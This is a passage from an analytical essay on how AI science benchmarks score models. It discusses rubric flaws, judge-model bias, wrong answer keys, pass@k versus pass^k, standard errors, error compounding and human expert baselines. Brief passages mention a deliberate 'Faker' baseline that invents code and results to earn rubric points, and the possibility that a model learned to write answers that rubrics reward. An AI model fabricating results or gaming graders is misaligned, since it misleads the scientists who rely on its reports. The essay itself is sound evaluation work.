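The tolerances in this rubric are also inconsistent, so the same measurement can meet one criterion and fail another. An answer earns one point for finding F3 in 80% to 90% of the spots outside the tumour, and two points for a specificity of 12% to 16%. Specificity normally means the share of spots outside the tumour that lack the protein, which is 100% minus the first percentage. A model that finds F3 in 82% of those spots earns the first point but loses the other two because its specificity is 18%.

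### Credit for everything except the decision

In another example, the model must judge whether experiments in mice that carry human microglia, the brain's immune cells, are enough evidence to support an antibody against Alzheimer's disease. The rubric's answer is no, but that conclusion earns only 5 of the 72 points. The other 67 are for naming particular limitations of the experiments, so a model that listed every limitation but concluded that the evidence was sufficient would score 93%.

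Partial credit works especially badly when a single error ruins the result. In the DNA-assembly task, the model plans how to join three fragments and insert them into a larger piece of DNA. The pieces join only if their ends match. A model that gets the outer end of the last fragment wrong loses at most 8.5 points out of 100 and still passes comfortably, even though its plan wouldn't work. A program that checks the complete plan, as in LABBench2, would catch the error.

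The same rubric also shows why a judge model has to understand the science. It gives one of the ends as "GC" because the next two letters already belong to the neighbouring part of the primer. A model that wrote out the full four-letter end, GCTT, would have designed the same primer, but a judge that only compared letters would deduct six points.

Six printed examples are too few to show how common such rubrics are among the 750 tasks, but the difficulty isn't limited to LifeSciBench. Reilly and colleagues grade each of their 20 laboratory tasks on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided to do next. On average, GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. They also found that agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, so a reader who saw only the 40.8% might wrongly think that GPT-6 Astra makes the right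 choice about two times in five.

Giving the central decision more weight would help. A designer could also make it compulsory, so that no number of minor points can make up for getting it wrong. This requires the designer to be very sure that the rubric's decision is the only defensible one.

### What models scored on LifeSciBench

Liu and colleagues tested five models. The best was GPT-Rosalind, a version of OpenAI's technology specialised for the life sciences.

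| Model | Mean score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 0.576 | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.519 | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.515 | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.479 | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.399 | 13.0% |

GPT-Rosalind's mean score is 11% higher than GPT-5.5's, but its pass rate is 40% higher. A small improvement can lift many answers over a pass mark if they were just below it.

On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points but passed less than 20% of the time. According to Liu and colleagues, such answers can miss a required constraint, use the wrong evidence, leave a calculation incomplete or never reach a usable decision. An answer with an incomplete calculation might save hours for a scientist who can spot the gap and finish the work, but someone who can't would be better off without it. The mean score gives these answers at least half the points, while the pass rate counts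 most of them as failures, so neither number describes their value well.

GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the time on text-only tasks and 28.1% on tasks with files or links. GPT-5.5 also did worse on tasks with files or links, at 21.9% compared with 29.9%. Liu and colleagues conclude that using such material is a major bottleneck, especially when the model must extract information from large files or complex figures. This is plausible, but the two groups contain different tasks, and those with files or links may be harder for other reasons. LABBench2's figure questions are better evidence because models answer the same question with and without the source.

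GPT-Rosalind passed only 14.8% of the time on tasks with numeric answers and 24.0% on those that required an exact sequence or structure. OpenAI acknowledges that stricter grading may partly explain these low pass rates, since a small difference in calculation or format can push an answer below the pass mark. It also argues that the failures matter scientifically, because laboratories often need a sequence they can use as written.

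The gains over GPT-5.5 follow the same pattern. GPT-Rosalind scored 0.086 higher on criteria about explaining mechanisms, but only 0.001 higher on criteria that asked for a sequence or other construct. The specialised model may have better scientific judgment but be no better at exact work, or it may have become better at writing the kind of answer that rubrics reward. The second possibility deserves some weight because OpenAI designed LifeSciBench to measure and continuously improve this model, according to the company's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*.

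Results from OpenAI's other tests are mixed. On GeneBench, which grades numeric answers, GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.5 by only 1.2 percentage points. On LabWorkBench, where models link changes in a laboratory procedure to their effects, GPT-Rosalind scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. OpenAI built that test from proprietary data, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers. Writing style might explain some of the gain on LifeSciBench, but the LabWorkBench result makes it unlikely to explain all of it.

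Newer scores are harder to interpret. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* lists LifeSciBench scores of 60.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 59.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, without stating whether these are mean scores or pass rates. They are probably mean scores, which would put Astra slightly ahead of GPT-Rosalind's mean score of 57.6%. If they are pass rates, Astra is far ahead of GPT-Rosalind's pass rate of 36.1%. The set of tasks may also have changed, since a footnote refers to the test as "LifeSciBench Gold v1".

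According to the same footnote, the table has no LifeSciBench scores for two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, because they refuse to answer most of the questions. A refusal earns no points under a rubric, so their scores would have been very low and would have reflected Anthropic's safety restrictions more than the models' knowledge of biology. Leaving them out is reasonable, but it means the highest score in the table isn't necessarily the highest that any existing model could achieve.

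### FrontierScience: short answers and research problems

FrontierScience is useful for comparing grading methods because its two parts use different ones. The Olympiad part has 100 public questions in physics, chemistry and biology, written by former medallists and coaches from international science competitions. Each question has a short answer. The Research part has 60 public problems written by scientists ranging from doctoral students to professors, who designed each problem to take at least three to five hours. A 10-point rubric covers both the reasoning and the result, and an answer needs at least 7 points to pass.

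At release in December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad part and 25% on the Research part, averaged over 20 trials per Olympiad question and 30 per Research problem. The two parts have different pass criteria, so these scores don't show that models are three times better at exam questions than at research. An Olympiad answer only has to match the key, whereas a Research answer has to earn 7 points for steps that the problem's author chose. Using a different pass mark or average points, which Wang and colleagues say their rubrics also allow, would change the gap.

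OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) includes a graded sample answer to a problem about phthalocyanines, a family of dyes. The problem text states that chemists have traditionally made these molecules in a single step, which limits how far they can vary the structure. The rubric gives a full point for explaining this limitation, and the answer earned it largely by repeating the problem text. The answer also earned half a point each for general remarks about how the molecules behave in three kinds of measurement, but nothing on two criteria that required specific facts about how the new molecules form and react.

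The pass mark does stop vague answers of this kind. An answer that got half marks on every criterion would score 5 points and fail, but it would pass if the pass mark were 5.

Rubrics can also penalize experts for leaving out obvious points. Another problem is to explain why chemists would use a particular two-stage route to make a polymer. Part of one criterion requires the answer to contrast this route explicitly with older methods that give less control over the product. A chemist writing to a colleague might well consider that too obvious to mention. Longer and more explicit answers have an advantage here, as they do in LifeSciBench. OpenAI adjusts for length when it reports results on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, but it does not label its LifeSciBench scores as length-adjusted.

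Other companies' models have since passed GPT-5.2 on the Research part. In May 2026, Wizwand's *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research*, a page that collects published results, listed ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro at 33.4%, GPT-5.2 at 25.2%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 23.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 20%. The GPT-5.2 score is close to OpenAI's original figure, so the grading was probably similar. Another collection, LLM Stats' *FrontierScience Research*, lists Meta's Muse Spark at 38.3%. All these models are now several generations old. The current best models would very likely score higher, though OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra doesn't include FrontierScience.

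### How far to trust a judge model

Judge models are popular because rubrics require so much grading. FrontierScience runs each model 30 times on each of 60 problems, which produces 1,800 long answers per model. LifeSciBench has 19,020 criteria, so grading a single run of one model takes 19,020 decisions. OpenAI writes that human experts would ideally grade FrontierScience, but that this isn't practical at such a scale.

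The obvious way to check the judge is to have experts grade a sample of answers and compare their marks with the judge's. Liu and colleagues report doing this for LifeSciBench. They list the measures they used, including how closely the scores correlated and how often the experts and the judge agreed on whether an answer passed, but they give no figures for any of them and don't name the judge model. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting and publish its instructions. They write that its marks didn't differ meaningfully from people's, but they don't give figures either.

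Small grading errors matter because an answer needs 7 points to pass. Under FrontierScience's guidelines, the problem writers were to keep human and model grades within half a point of each other, so an answer that a person would give 6.5 points can get 7 from the model judge and pass.

LifeSciBench has more criteria per task, so the judge's errors are more likely to cancel out, but they can still change whether an answer passes. Suppose a rubric has 25 equally weighted criteria, an answer needs 18 to pass, and the judge has a 5% chance of misjudging each criterion, independently of the others and whether or not the answer meets it. An answer that meets exactly 18 criteria would fail about 48% of the time, while one that meets 17 would pass about 16% of the time. Wrongful failure is more likely because the answer that meets 18 criteria has 18 points it could lose by mistake and only seven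 it could gain.

The average score of the 18-point answer falls only slightly, from 72% to about 70%. A judge that is right 95% of the time is therefore accurate enough for a mean score, but it can be wrong about almost half of the answers exactly at the pass mark. The effect on a benchmark's overall pass rate depends on how many answers are near the mark.

Real judges make systematic errors, which may be worse than random ones. A judge that consistently accepts confident but vague statements will favour models that write them, and running more trials won't remove the bias. A judge may also favour answers that resemble its own. In FrontierScience, GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested. On the Research part, it tied with the newer GPT-5.2 and beat GPT-5.1, which surprised Wang and colleagues. GPT-5 could have scored well because it preferred its own style or because it is good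 at these problems. Having another company's model grade the same answers would help distinguish these explanations.

Changing the judge can also change a model's score. In an August 2026 update on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI warned that its graders, data and other details of measurement change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare its new results directly with those in older reports. The warning was about safety tests, but it applies equally to science benchmarks that use judge models. A score is much easier to interpret when the report names the judge and includes its instructions and the pass mark.

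### When the answer key is wrong

Even a perfect judge gives the wrong result if the answer key is wrong. The instructions for FrontierScience's Research part tell the judge to treat the rubric as the standard even if the answer appears right and the rubric wrong.

This rule is useful because a judge that could overrule the rubric would grade some answers by the experts' standard and others by its own, and it might give points to a persuasive wrong answer. But under the rule, a model loses points for being right whenever the expert made a mistake, and nobody reading the score would know. A designer could keep the rule and still have the judge report its disagreements separately, so that experts could recheck those problems.

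FrontierScience and LifeSciBench mostly try to prevent faulty answer keys through review before release. At least two experts reviewed each FrontierScience Research problem, and the team discarded problems on which the writer and reviewer couldn't agree. It selected 60 of more than 200 Research problems for the public set. LifeSciBench required at least 90% agreement among experts where a task had no verifiable answer. Another 453 reviewers then assessed the finished tasks. They gave their lowest ratings for scientific grounding, which covers whether a task is answerable and rests on suitable evidence. On that measure, 96.5% agreed that the tasks were sound, though only 77.1% agreed strongly.

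These ratings are reassuring about the tasks in general, but they don't measure how many errors the tasks contain. Judging that a task looks realistic and well supported takes much less work than solving it independently and comparing the result with the key. The faults in the cancer rubric, for example, only become visible when someone adds up the points for a particular answer.

No model can pass 171 of the tasks in LifeSciBench, or 22.8% of the total. Liu and colleagues present these tasks as room for future models to improve. Most of them may well be difficult, but some may have faulty rubrics. To estimate roughly how many are impossible to pass as written, experts could solve a random sample of the 171 without seeing the rubrics, and a different group could grade their answers.

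In a benchmark based on real decisions, the answer key can also conflict with good science without containing a factual error. Reilly and colleagues grade agents against what a laboratory chose to do. Laboratories make those choices with limited money and time, and sometimes they choose badly. An agent would lose points for proposing a better experiment than the one the laboratory ran.

Faulty answer keys distort scores more as models improve. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's tasks have a wrong key and that a model can solve 30% of all the tasks, including 30% of those with wrong keys. The faulty keys lower its score by about 1.5 percentage points. A model that can solve every task loses 5 points and scores only 95%. On GPQA, the older set of graduate-level questions, the six models in OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra all score between 92.6% and 96.0%. At that level, a handful of wrong keys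 could decide which model ranks first.

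## Reading a pass rate

The pass rate is an average over trials and then over tasks. If a benchmark has *N* tasks and the model succeeds *c*ᵢ times in *n*ᵢ trials of task *i*, the pass rate is (1/*N*) Σ *c*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ. Averaging within each task first gives every task the same weight, even if testers ran some more often.

The pass rate is the chance that a single trial of a randomly chosen task from the benchmark succeeds. It does not indicate whether a second trial of the same task would help.

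### Two models with the same 30%

Suppose two models both have a pass rate of 30%. The first has a 30% chance of solving each task on any try. The second always solves the same 30% of the tasks and never solves the others. Each model gets five tries at every task.

| | 30% chance on every task | Always solves 30% of tasks, never the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 30% | 30% |
| Share of tasks solved at least once in five tries | 83% | 30% |
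| Share of tasks solved in all five tries | 0.2% | 30% |

The first model has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of failing five times in a row and about a 0.2% chance (0.3⁵) of succeeding five times in a row. For the second model, four of the five tries waste money.

Real models fall between these extremes. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a coding benchmark, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 had the same pass rate, 34.7%, but GLM-5.2 was more consistent, solving 22.2% of the tasks in all three tries compared with Kimi-K3's 15.3%. If every task had been equally hard for them, both models would have solved about 4% of the tasks every time and 72% at least once. GLM-5.2 actually solved 48.6% at least once and Kimi-K3 solved 51.4%, so both were roughly midway between the extremes.

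Two models can rank differently depending on whether they must pass a task once or on every attempt. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking work, gave models eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. A Gemini model passed 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times. A Claude Opus model passed 17 at least once and six all eight times.

Any unevenness in difficulty moves the results towards the second column of the table. If a model never solves one task and solves another 60% of the time, its pass rate is 30%, and on average it succeeds twice in a row on 18% of the tasks (half of 0.6²). A model with a 30% chance on both would do so on 9%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves in general that uneven chances can only raise the rate of repeated success above what the average would suggest.

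A model's repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent in practice. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian of METR's runs, in which a model attempts each task several times. In 83% of these sets of attempts, all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

Results on scientific tasks are similar. Li and Ho report that GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 33.2% on the April version of GeneBench but scored below 20% on 60.2% of the problems. Those problems contributed at most about 12 points to the average, so the model must have succeeded more than half the time, on average, on the rest.

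### Success at least once and success every time

Benchmark reports often print these two measures as pass@k (at least one success in *k* tries) and pass^k (success in all *k*). Testers usually run more trials than *k* and estimate both from the same data. Let *n* be the number of trials of a task, *c* the number of successes, and C(*n*, *k*) the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of *n*. Then

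- at least one success in *k* tries: 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)
- success in all *k* tries: C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

and the benchmark's figure is the average over tasks. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced the second measure. The first is older and comes from work on code generation.

Both formulas count groups of trials. Suppose a model succeeds in three trials out of ten. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five of the ten trials, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures. The estimated chance of at least one success in five tries is therefore 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. The estimated chance of success in all five tries is zero, because three successes can't fill a group of five.

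| Tries (*k*) | At least one success | Success in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 53.3% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 70.8% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 91.7% | 0% |

The last row differs from the 83% and 0.2% in the earlier table because the 30% there was the task's true chance of success, while here it is an estimate from ten trials. A task with a true chance of 30% will sometimes succeed once in ten trials and sometimes five times. Over all possible outcomes, the formula's answers average exactly 83%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses simulations to show that putting the observed rate directly into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* gives a biased estimate. That estimate is too low on average, and putting the observed rate into *p*^*k* gives one that is too high.

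The bias shrinks as the number of trials grows, and some testers accept it. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) covers 507 business tasks with 20 trials each. It uses *p*^*k* because the exact formula returns zero for every task with fewer than *k* successes. For example, with *k* = 5, the exact formula returns zero for a task with three successes in ten trials, but this doesn't prove that five successes in a row are impossible.

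Both formulas also assume that the trials are interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this holds only if earlier trials change nothing for later ones. If an agent overwrites the raw yeast measurements in its first trial, for example, the second trial starts with altered data.

At least one success in *k* attempts is the right measure for a user who can easily recognise a correct answer. Three of the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science are in formal mathematics, where a program checks proofs. A mathematician with such a task can run the agent five times and keep whichever proof the program accepts, losing only the money spent on the failed runs.

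A user who can't check the agent's answers needs to know how often it succeeds in all *k* tries, or at least its plain pass rate. For a single use, the pass rate is the chance of a correct answer. Success in all *k* tries is relevant when somebody relies on the same task again and again. If a lab has an agent analyse the same kind of plate every night and acts on the result, one correct result in five nights is no help.

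The choice of measure can change which models look good. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models five times each on multi-step jobs using web services. The share of tasks solved at least once differed by only seven percentage points between the best and worst models, while the share solved all five times differed by 44. The cheapest of the 19 might therefore be a reasonable purchase, but only for someone who can check the results.

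### How precise a score from 70 tasks is

A different set of tasks, or a second run on the same ones, would have given a different score. The standard error measures how large such differences typically are. In *GameLogicBench*, repeating the whole test changed a model's score by about four points, or two or three tasks. That figure doesn't include the variation from choosing different tasks.

The first release of Terminal-Bench-Science, version 0.1, for example, has 70 tasks. At launch, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4%. Each model ran three independent trials per task, or 210 in total. The published scores fit a denominator of 210, since 63 successes give 30.0% and 47 give 22.4%. No whole number of successes out of 70 gives 22.4%.

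The standard error of a pass rate *p* from *M* independent results is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*M*). If all 210 trials count as independent, Opus 5's standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/210), or 3.2 points. But three trials of the same task aren't independent evidence of how well the model does on scientific tasks. In the extreme case where they always agree, the second and third trials add no information, so *M* is 70 and the standard error is 5.5 points.

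The actual standard error is between these two figures. If *r* is the correlation between two trials of the same task, the standard error is 3.2 × √(1 + 2*r*), which is 4.5 points for *r* = 0.5. The usual 95% range is about two standard errors either way, so the range around Opus 5's 30% is 24% to 36% if *r* = 0 and 19% to 41% if *r* = 1.

Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, a leaderboard page from a company that helps fund the benchmark, gives Opus 5's score as 30% ±3.2. The page doesn't define the "±", but 3.2 is exactly what the formula gives as one standard error for 210 independent trials. Many readers will take it for a 95% range. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from Anthropic, warns against pooling trials as if they were independent. Miller recommends averaging the trials within each task first and calculating the standard error from those averages,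 which gives the correct figure without an estimate of *r*.

Running more trials per task reduces the standard error only up to a limit. Miller gives an example in which the model's chances of success on the tasks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. For a benchmark with 70 such tasks, the standard error would be 6.0 points with one trial per task and 4.5 with three. With infinitely many trials it would still be 3.5, because the 70 tasks are only a sample, so the designers would have to write more tasks to reduce it further.

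The tasks also have to be different from one another. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. LABBench2's 400 DNA-sequence tasks are similarly related, since they come from 20 templates. If a model tends to get all the variations of a template right or all of them wrong, the 400 tasks provide little more information than 20 would.

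Even a correct standard error measures only random sampling error, not the bias from choosing tasks for their difficulty, which may well be larger.

### Comparing models task by task

At launch, Opus 5 led Sol by 7.6 points. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. This is 4.3 points under the optimistic assumption and 7.4 under the pessimistic one. The lead is therefore between 1.0 and 1.8 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about two, so it could be due to chance.

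That calculation ignores useful information, because both models attempted the same 70 tasks and can be compared task by task. Suppose for simplicity that each had one trial per task, and that Opus 5 solved 21 and Sol 16. If Opus 5 solved everything that Sol did and five more, the models differed on only those five tasks, all in Opus 5's favor. Five flips of a fair coin all land the same way about 6% of the time. If the two models solved entirely different tasks, they differed on 37, of which Opus 5 solved 21 and Sol 16. In 37 flips, a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about half the time. The evidence that Opus 5 is better is therefore much stronger in the first case, even though the scores are the same in both.

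Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference between the models' scores on each task and then the standard error of those differences. Models tend to do badly on the same tasks, and the more closely their scores correlate, the smaller this standard error becomes. With a correlation of 0.5, the pessimistic estimate of 7.4 points falls to 5.2. Adding repeated trials reduces it further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error at 4 points with task-by-task comparison alone and 1 to 2 points when testers also average over many answers to each problem.

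Readers can do this only if the publisher releases results for each task. If it reports only the two percentages, they have to use the wider margin.

Scores for individual fields need even more caution because they rest on fewer trials. According to Terminal-Bench-Science, Grok 4.6 tied with Sol for second place in the engineering sciences, at 14.8%. That field has nine tasks and 27 trials per model, so each of the two models succeeded four times. In the mathematical sciences, Opus 5 came third with 13 successes, behind Claude Fable 5 with 17 and Sol with 16.

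Some differences are too big for sampling error to explain. Snorkel AI lists later scores of 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 63.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, which was released two months after Opus 5. The 33-point jump from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is more than four standard errors even on the pessimistic assumption. Task selection may exaggerate the jump a little, because the designers calibrated difficulty against Opus 5 and Sol, but most of the improvement must be real. The 4.8-point gap between the two new models is too small to show which is better, since it is about one standard error on the optimistic assumption and less on any other.

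### How errors compound over many steps

If an agent gets each step of a task right 95% of the time and the steps are independent, it gets twenty in a row right with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. To complete 90% of twenty-step tasks, it would have to get 99.5% of the steps right.

The completion rate depends heavily on whether errors are independent. At 95% per step, an agent makes an average of one error per twenty-step run. It completes no runs if each contains exactly one error, and 95% of them if all the errors fall in the same 5% of runs. A step score of 95% is therefore compatible with any completion rate from 0% to 95%. Independent errors give a rate of about 36%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independent compounding as a useful starting assumption, not an established law.

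AstaBench is a suite of science benchmarks from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). In its hardest part, E2E-Bench-Hard, an agent is given a research idea about language processing and has to write code, run experiments and report the results. A judge model then decides which of the required steps the agent completed. In *AstaBench*, Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) report step scores of up to about 70%, but the best agents completed every step in only 3% of the tasks. They explain this gap by compounding, since an agent with a 70% chance of completing each step would complete all of ten steps only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰).

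The match is weak evidence for the formula. E2E-Bench-Hard has 40 test tasks, so 3% is one task. Bragg and colleagues also write that a task typically has 10 to 15 steps, and with 15 steps the same formula predicts 0.5%. One success in 40 tasks is compatible with both predictions and many others.

A newer result allows a somewhat better test. In *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran their own research agent, which uses a DeepSeek model, on the same 40 tasks. The agent met 416 of 507 required rubric items, or 82.1%, and met every item on four tasks. Tasks had an average of 12.7 items, so if items were met independently, the agent would complete about 0.821^12.7, or 8%, of the tasks, which is about three. The standard deviation of the task scores was 0.12, close to the 0.11 expected under independence.

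The steps were not independent. In a task about extracting medication details, the agent lost six items at once because it had no access to two older language models that the task required. The most common omission was spread across many tasks. In 16 of them, the agent did too few repeated runs or too little statistical testing, which usually lost it only an item or two but was enough to make the task incomplete. The same number of errors leaves more tasks complete when they are concentrated in a few tasks than when they are spread out. The effects of the two patterns seem to have roughly cancelled out.

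Li and colleagues also compare their 10% with the 3% of the earlier agents. The difference is between four tasks and one, too few for a firm conclusion, and the conditions differed. Their agent used its own tools, and Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) announced a new judge model that is stricter about fabricated results and placeholder code. The stricter judge would, if anything, make the newer agent's improvement look smaller.

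An agent can also earn some of the points in a step score without doing the work. Ai2 includes a baseline called Faker, which invents a report, code and results. It gets 25.4% of the items on E2E-Bench-Hard, according to Li and colleagues, but never completed a task in Bragg and colleagues' results. A step score of 50% is therefore well short of halfway from nothing to a finished study.

Outside science, Wan and colleagues tested compounding more directly by running parts of a job separately and then as a chain. The models passed 93% of the separate parts. If the parts were independent, that rate would predict passing 23% of the twenty-part chains, but the models passed 74%, or 61% counting the chains that no model passed. Wan and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by multiplying the pass rates for the matching parts, and the models still did 33 points better than independence predicts.

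Part of that gap comes from how the chains work. The grader checks only the final answer and the earlier results it depends on, and a typical successful run of a twenty-part chain took 14 calls to the web services, fewer than one per part. Many of the steps weren't things the agent had to get right. The same doubt applies to any prediction that starts from a list of steps, because whoever wrote the list decided how many there are.

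Long tasks can also make each step harder. Zhao ran four experiments in which two open models did an artificial task at two lengths, one twice the other. The first steps were the same at both lengths, but accuracy on them was lower in the longer version every time. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to read. If research tasks behave this way, a step score measured on short tasks will be too high for long ones, even if the errors are independent.

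### When an unreliable assistant saves time

An assistant that fails more often than it succeeds can still save time, provided that checking its work is much quicker than doing the task. Suppose a task takes a scientist *H* hours by hand, checking the agent's answer takes *C* hours, and the agent's pass rate is *p*. The scientist checks every answer, recognises every error, and does the task by hand whenever the agent has failed. The expected time is *C* + (1 − *p*)*H*, compared with *H* without the agent, so the expected saving is

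*pH* − *C*.

The agent is worth using if *p* is greater than *C*/*H*.

If an expert needs *H* = 30 hours for a task, checking takes *C* = 6 hours and the pass rate is *p* = 0.315, the agent saves 9.45 − 6, or about 3.5 hours per task. It saves time only if its pass rate is above 20%. The values of *H* and *p* are in line with the estimated expert time for a GeneBench-Pro problem and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro's pass rate on that benchmark, but the six hours of checking is a guess.

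Few scientists catch every error. Suppose they miss a share *m* of the wrong answers, and each missed error eventually costs *L* hours, for example in experiments that follow up a false result. A wrong answer now costs *H* hours if they catch it and *L* if they don't, so the saving becomes

*H* − *C* − (1 − *p*)[(1 − *m*)*H* + *mL*].

With *m* = 0.2 and *L* = 100, again invented for illustration, this is 30 − 6 − 0.685 × (24 + 20), a loss of about 6 hours per task. The same agent saved half a working day in the earlier calculation.

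The formula is easier to interpret in the equivalent form (*pH* − *C*) − (1 − *p*)*m*(*L* − *H*). The first part is the time saved with perfect checking, and the second is the time lost to errors that get through. With these numbers, the scientist has to catch about 93% of the wrong answers to break even. A higher pass rate increases the first part and leaves fewer errors to miss. At 68%, GPT-6 Astra's score on Terminal-Bench-Science, the same careless checker would save about 10 hours per task.

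These are averages over many tasks, and they don't account for the fact that a scientist doing the task by hand can also get it wrong, that a checker may reject a correct answer and redo the work unnecessarily, or that a failed attempt may still contain useful work. A lab that wanted to use the formula would have to measure *C* and *m* for its own staff, and *m* is hard to measure because people don't know which errors they missed.

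After a failed attempt, the scientist could run the agent again before starting the task by hand. Whether this is worthwhile also depends on how the successes are distributed across tasks. With perfect checking, a second try is worth another *C* hours only if its chance of success is above 20%. If the agent has a 31.5% chance on every task, a second try is worthwhile, and so is a third. But if it always solves the same 31.5% of tasks and never the others, a second try can't succeed, and the scientist spends six hours checking another wrong answer.

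A lab that could tell in advance which tasks the agent always solves would give it only those. It would save 24 hours on each of them and lose nothing on the rest, so its average saving would be 7.6 hours per task instead of 3.5. The pass rate is the same in both cases, and the whole difference comes from knowing which tasks to give the agent.

Running an agent usually costs less than having a scientist check its work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* defines the cost per success as the total cost of all attempts, including failures, repairs and review, divided by the number of successes. Snorkel AI lists a total cost of $6,990 for Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench-Science and $4,997 for GPT-6 Astra. If those totals cover all 210 trials, each success cost about $111 with Opus 5 and $35 with Astra. Neither figure includes review. In the illustration above, where 31.5% of attempts pass and each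 attempt takes six hours to check, a scientist spends 19 hours checking for every correct answer.

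## Comparing models with human experts

Anyone who calls a model "PhD-level" or "better than experts" needs to know how a typical scientist would score on the benchmark, which is easy to guess wrong, though a lab can work out whether an agent saves time without this information. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 558 attempts by skilled professionals at tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and only 286 (51%) succeeded. A model that succeeded half the time on such tasks would be roughly level with these professionals, but it would look mediocre to a reader who assumed that experts nearly always pass.

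### What a fair comparison requires

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing a large sample of people with the same instructions, answer format and tools as the model. Because it deals with general abilities, it proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample would be useless for the yeast task, because hardly anyone in it would know how a dried-out well affects a reading. Testing a claim about PhD-level work requires a comparison with people who have PhDs in the relevant subject.

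The expertise needed for a fair comparison can be very specific. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix issues in METR's own code than the people who maintain it. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Both groups were professional programmers, so whether the models matched a professional depended on which group METR used for comparison. A geneticist who has never grown yeast in a 96-well plate would probably, like the contractors, take longer than someone who does that task routinely.

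When human experts can use AI, the test compares a model working alone with a person who has a model's help, rather than with a person alone. *CO-Bench* (2025), a set of optimisation problems, used its own authors as the "human experts". They spent about as long as the agents and could use any tool, including AI. They already knew the problems, which probably raised their scores, and nobody can tell how they would have done without AI.

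The experts also need a reason to try hard, and there must be enough of them. If their scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of five experts has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The number of experts matters even more when the baseline is the best score instead of the average. If scores are normally distributed around 60 with the same spread, the best of two experts will score about 66 on average and the best of ten about 75, so "the model beat the best expert" is a much stronger claim with ten experts than with two.

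Most benchmark reports don't give readers enough information to check a comparison between models and humans. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, counted 146 papers with a human baseline and 305 without one. *HumanVQA* (2026) covers 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

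### GPQA and the 70% baseline

The best-known comparison with PhDs comes from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark was released in November 2023, against an expert baseline of 70%, and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later.

Wang and colleagues credit the 70% to the paper that introduced GPQA, but it more likely comes from a later test at OpenAI. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer GPQA Diamond, the hardest set of questions, and compared their results with those of its new model, o1 (*Learning to reason with LLMs*, 2024). The experts scored just under 70%, according to a news report quoted by Human Progress. If so, the 39% and the 70% come from different experiments, possibly with different questions.

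o1 was the first model to beat the experts. It got 77.3% of the questions right on a single try, but its accuracy was very uneven: 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. OpenAI's announcement gives no breakdown for the experts. If the chemists among them also averaged 70%, they beat o1 at chemistry. The announcement also leaves out how many experts took part, how long they had and what tools they could use. OpenAI's own conclusion was modest. It wrote that o1 was better at "some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve" and not more capable than a PhD in all respects.

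GPT-5.2's score of 92% makes the overall lead too large for details of this kind to explain. It also suggests that most of the experts' misses, which came to three questions in ten, were real mistakes and not errors in the answer key, since a model that hasn't seen the key would rarely pick the same wrong answer as a faulty key. Under OpenAI's conditions, models had become better than people with PhDs at answering difficult exam questions.

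### LAB-Bench, where the experts skipped questions

FutureHouse's LAB-Bench also had a human baseline. Rodriques reported that in July 2024 every model did much worse than people on every kind of task, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowly beat them on one measure of reading tables.

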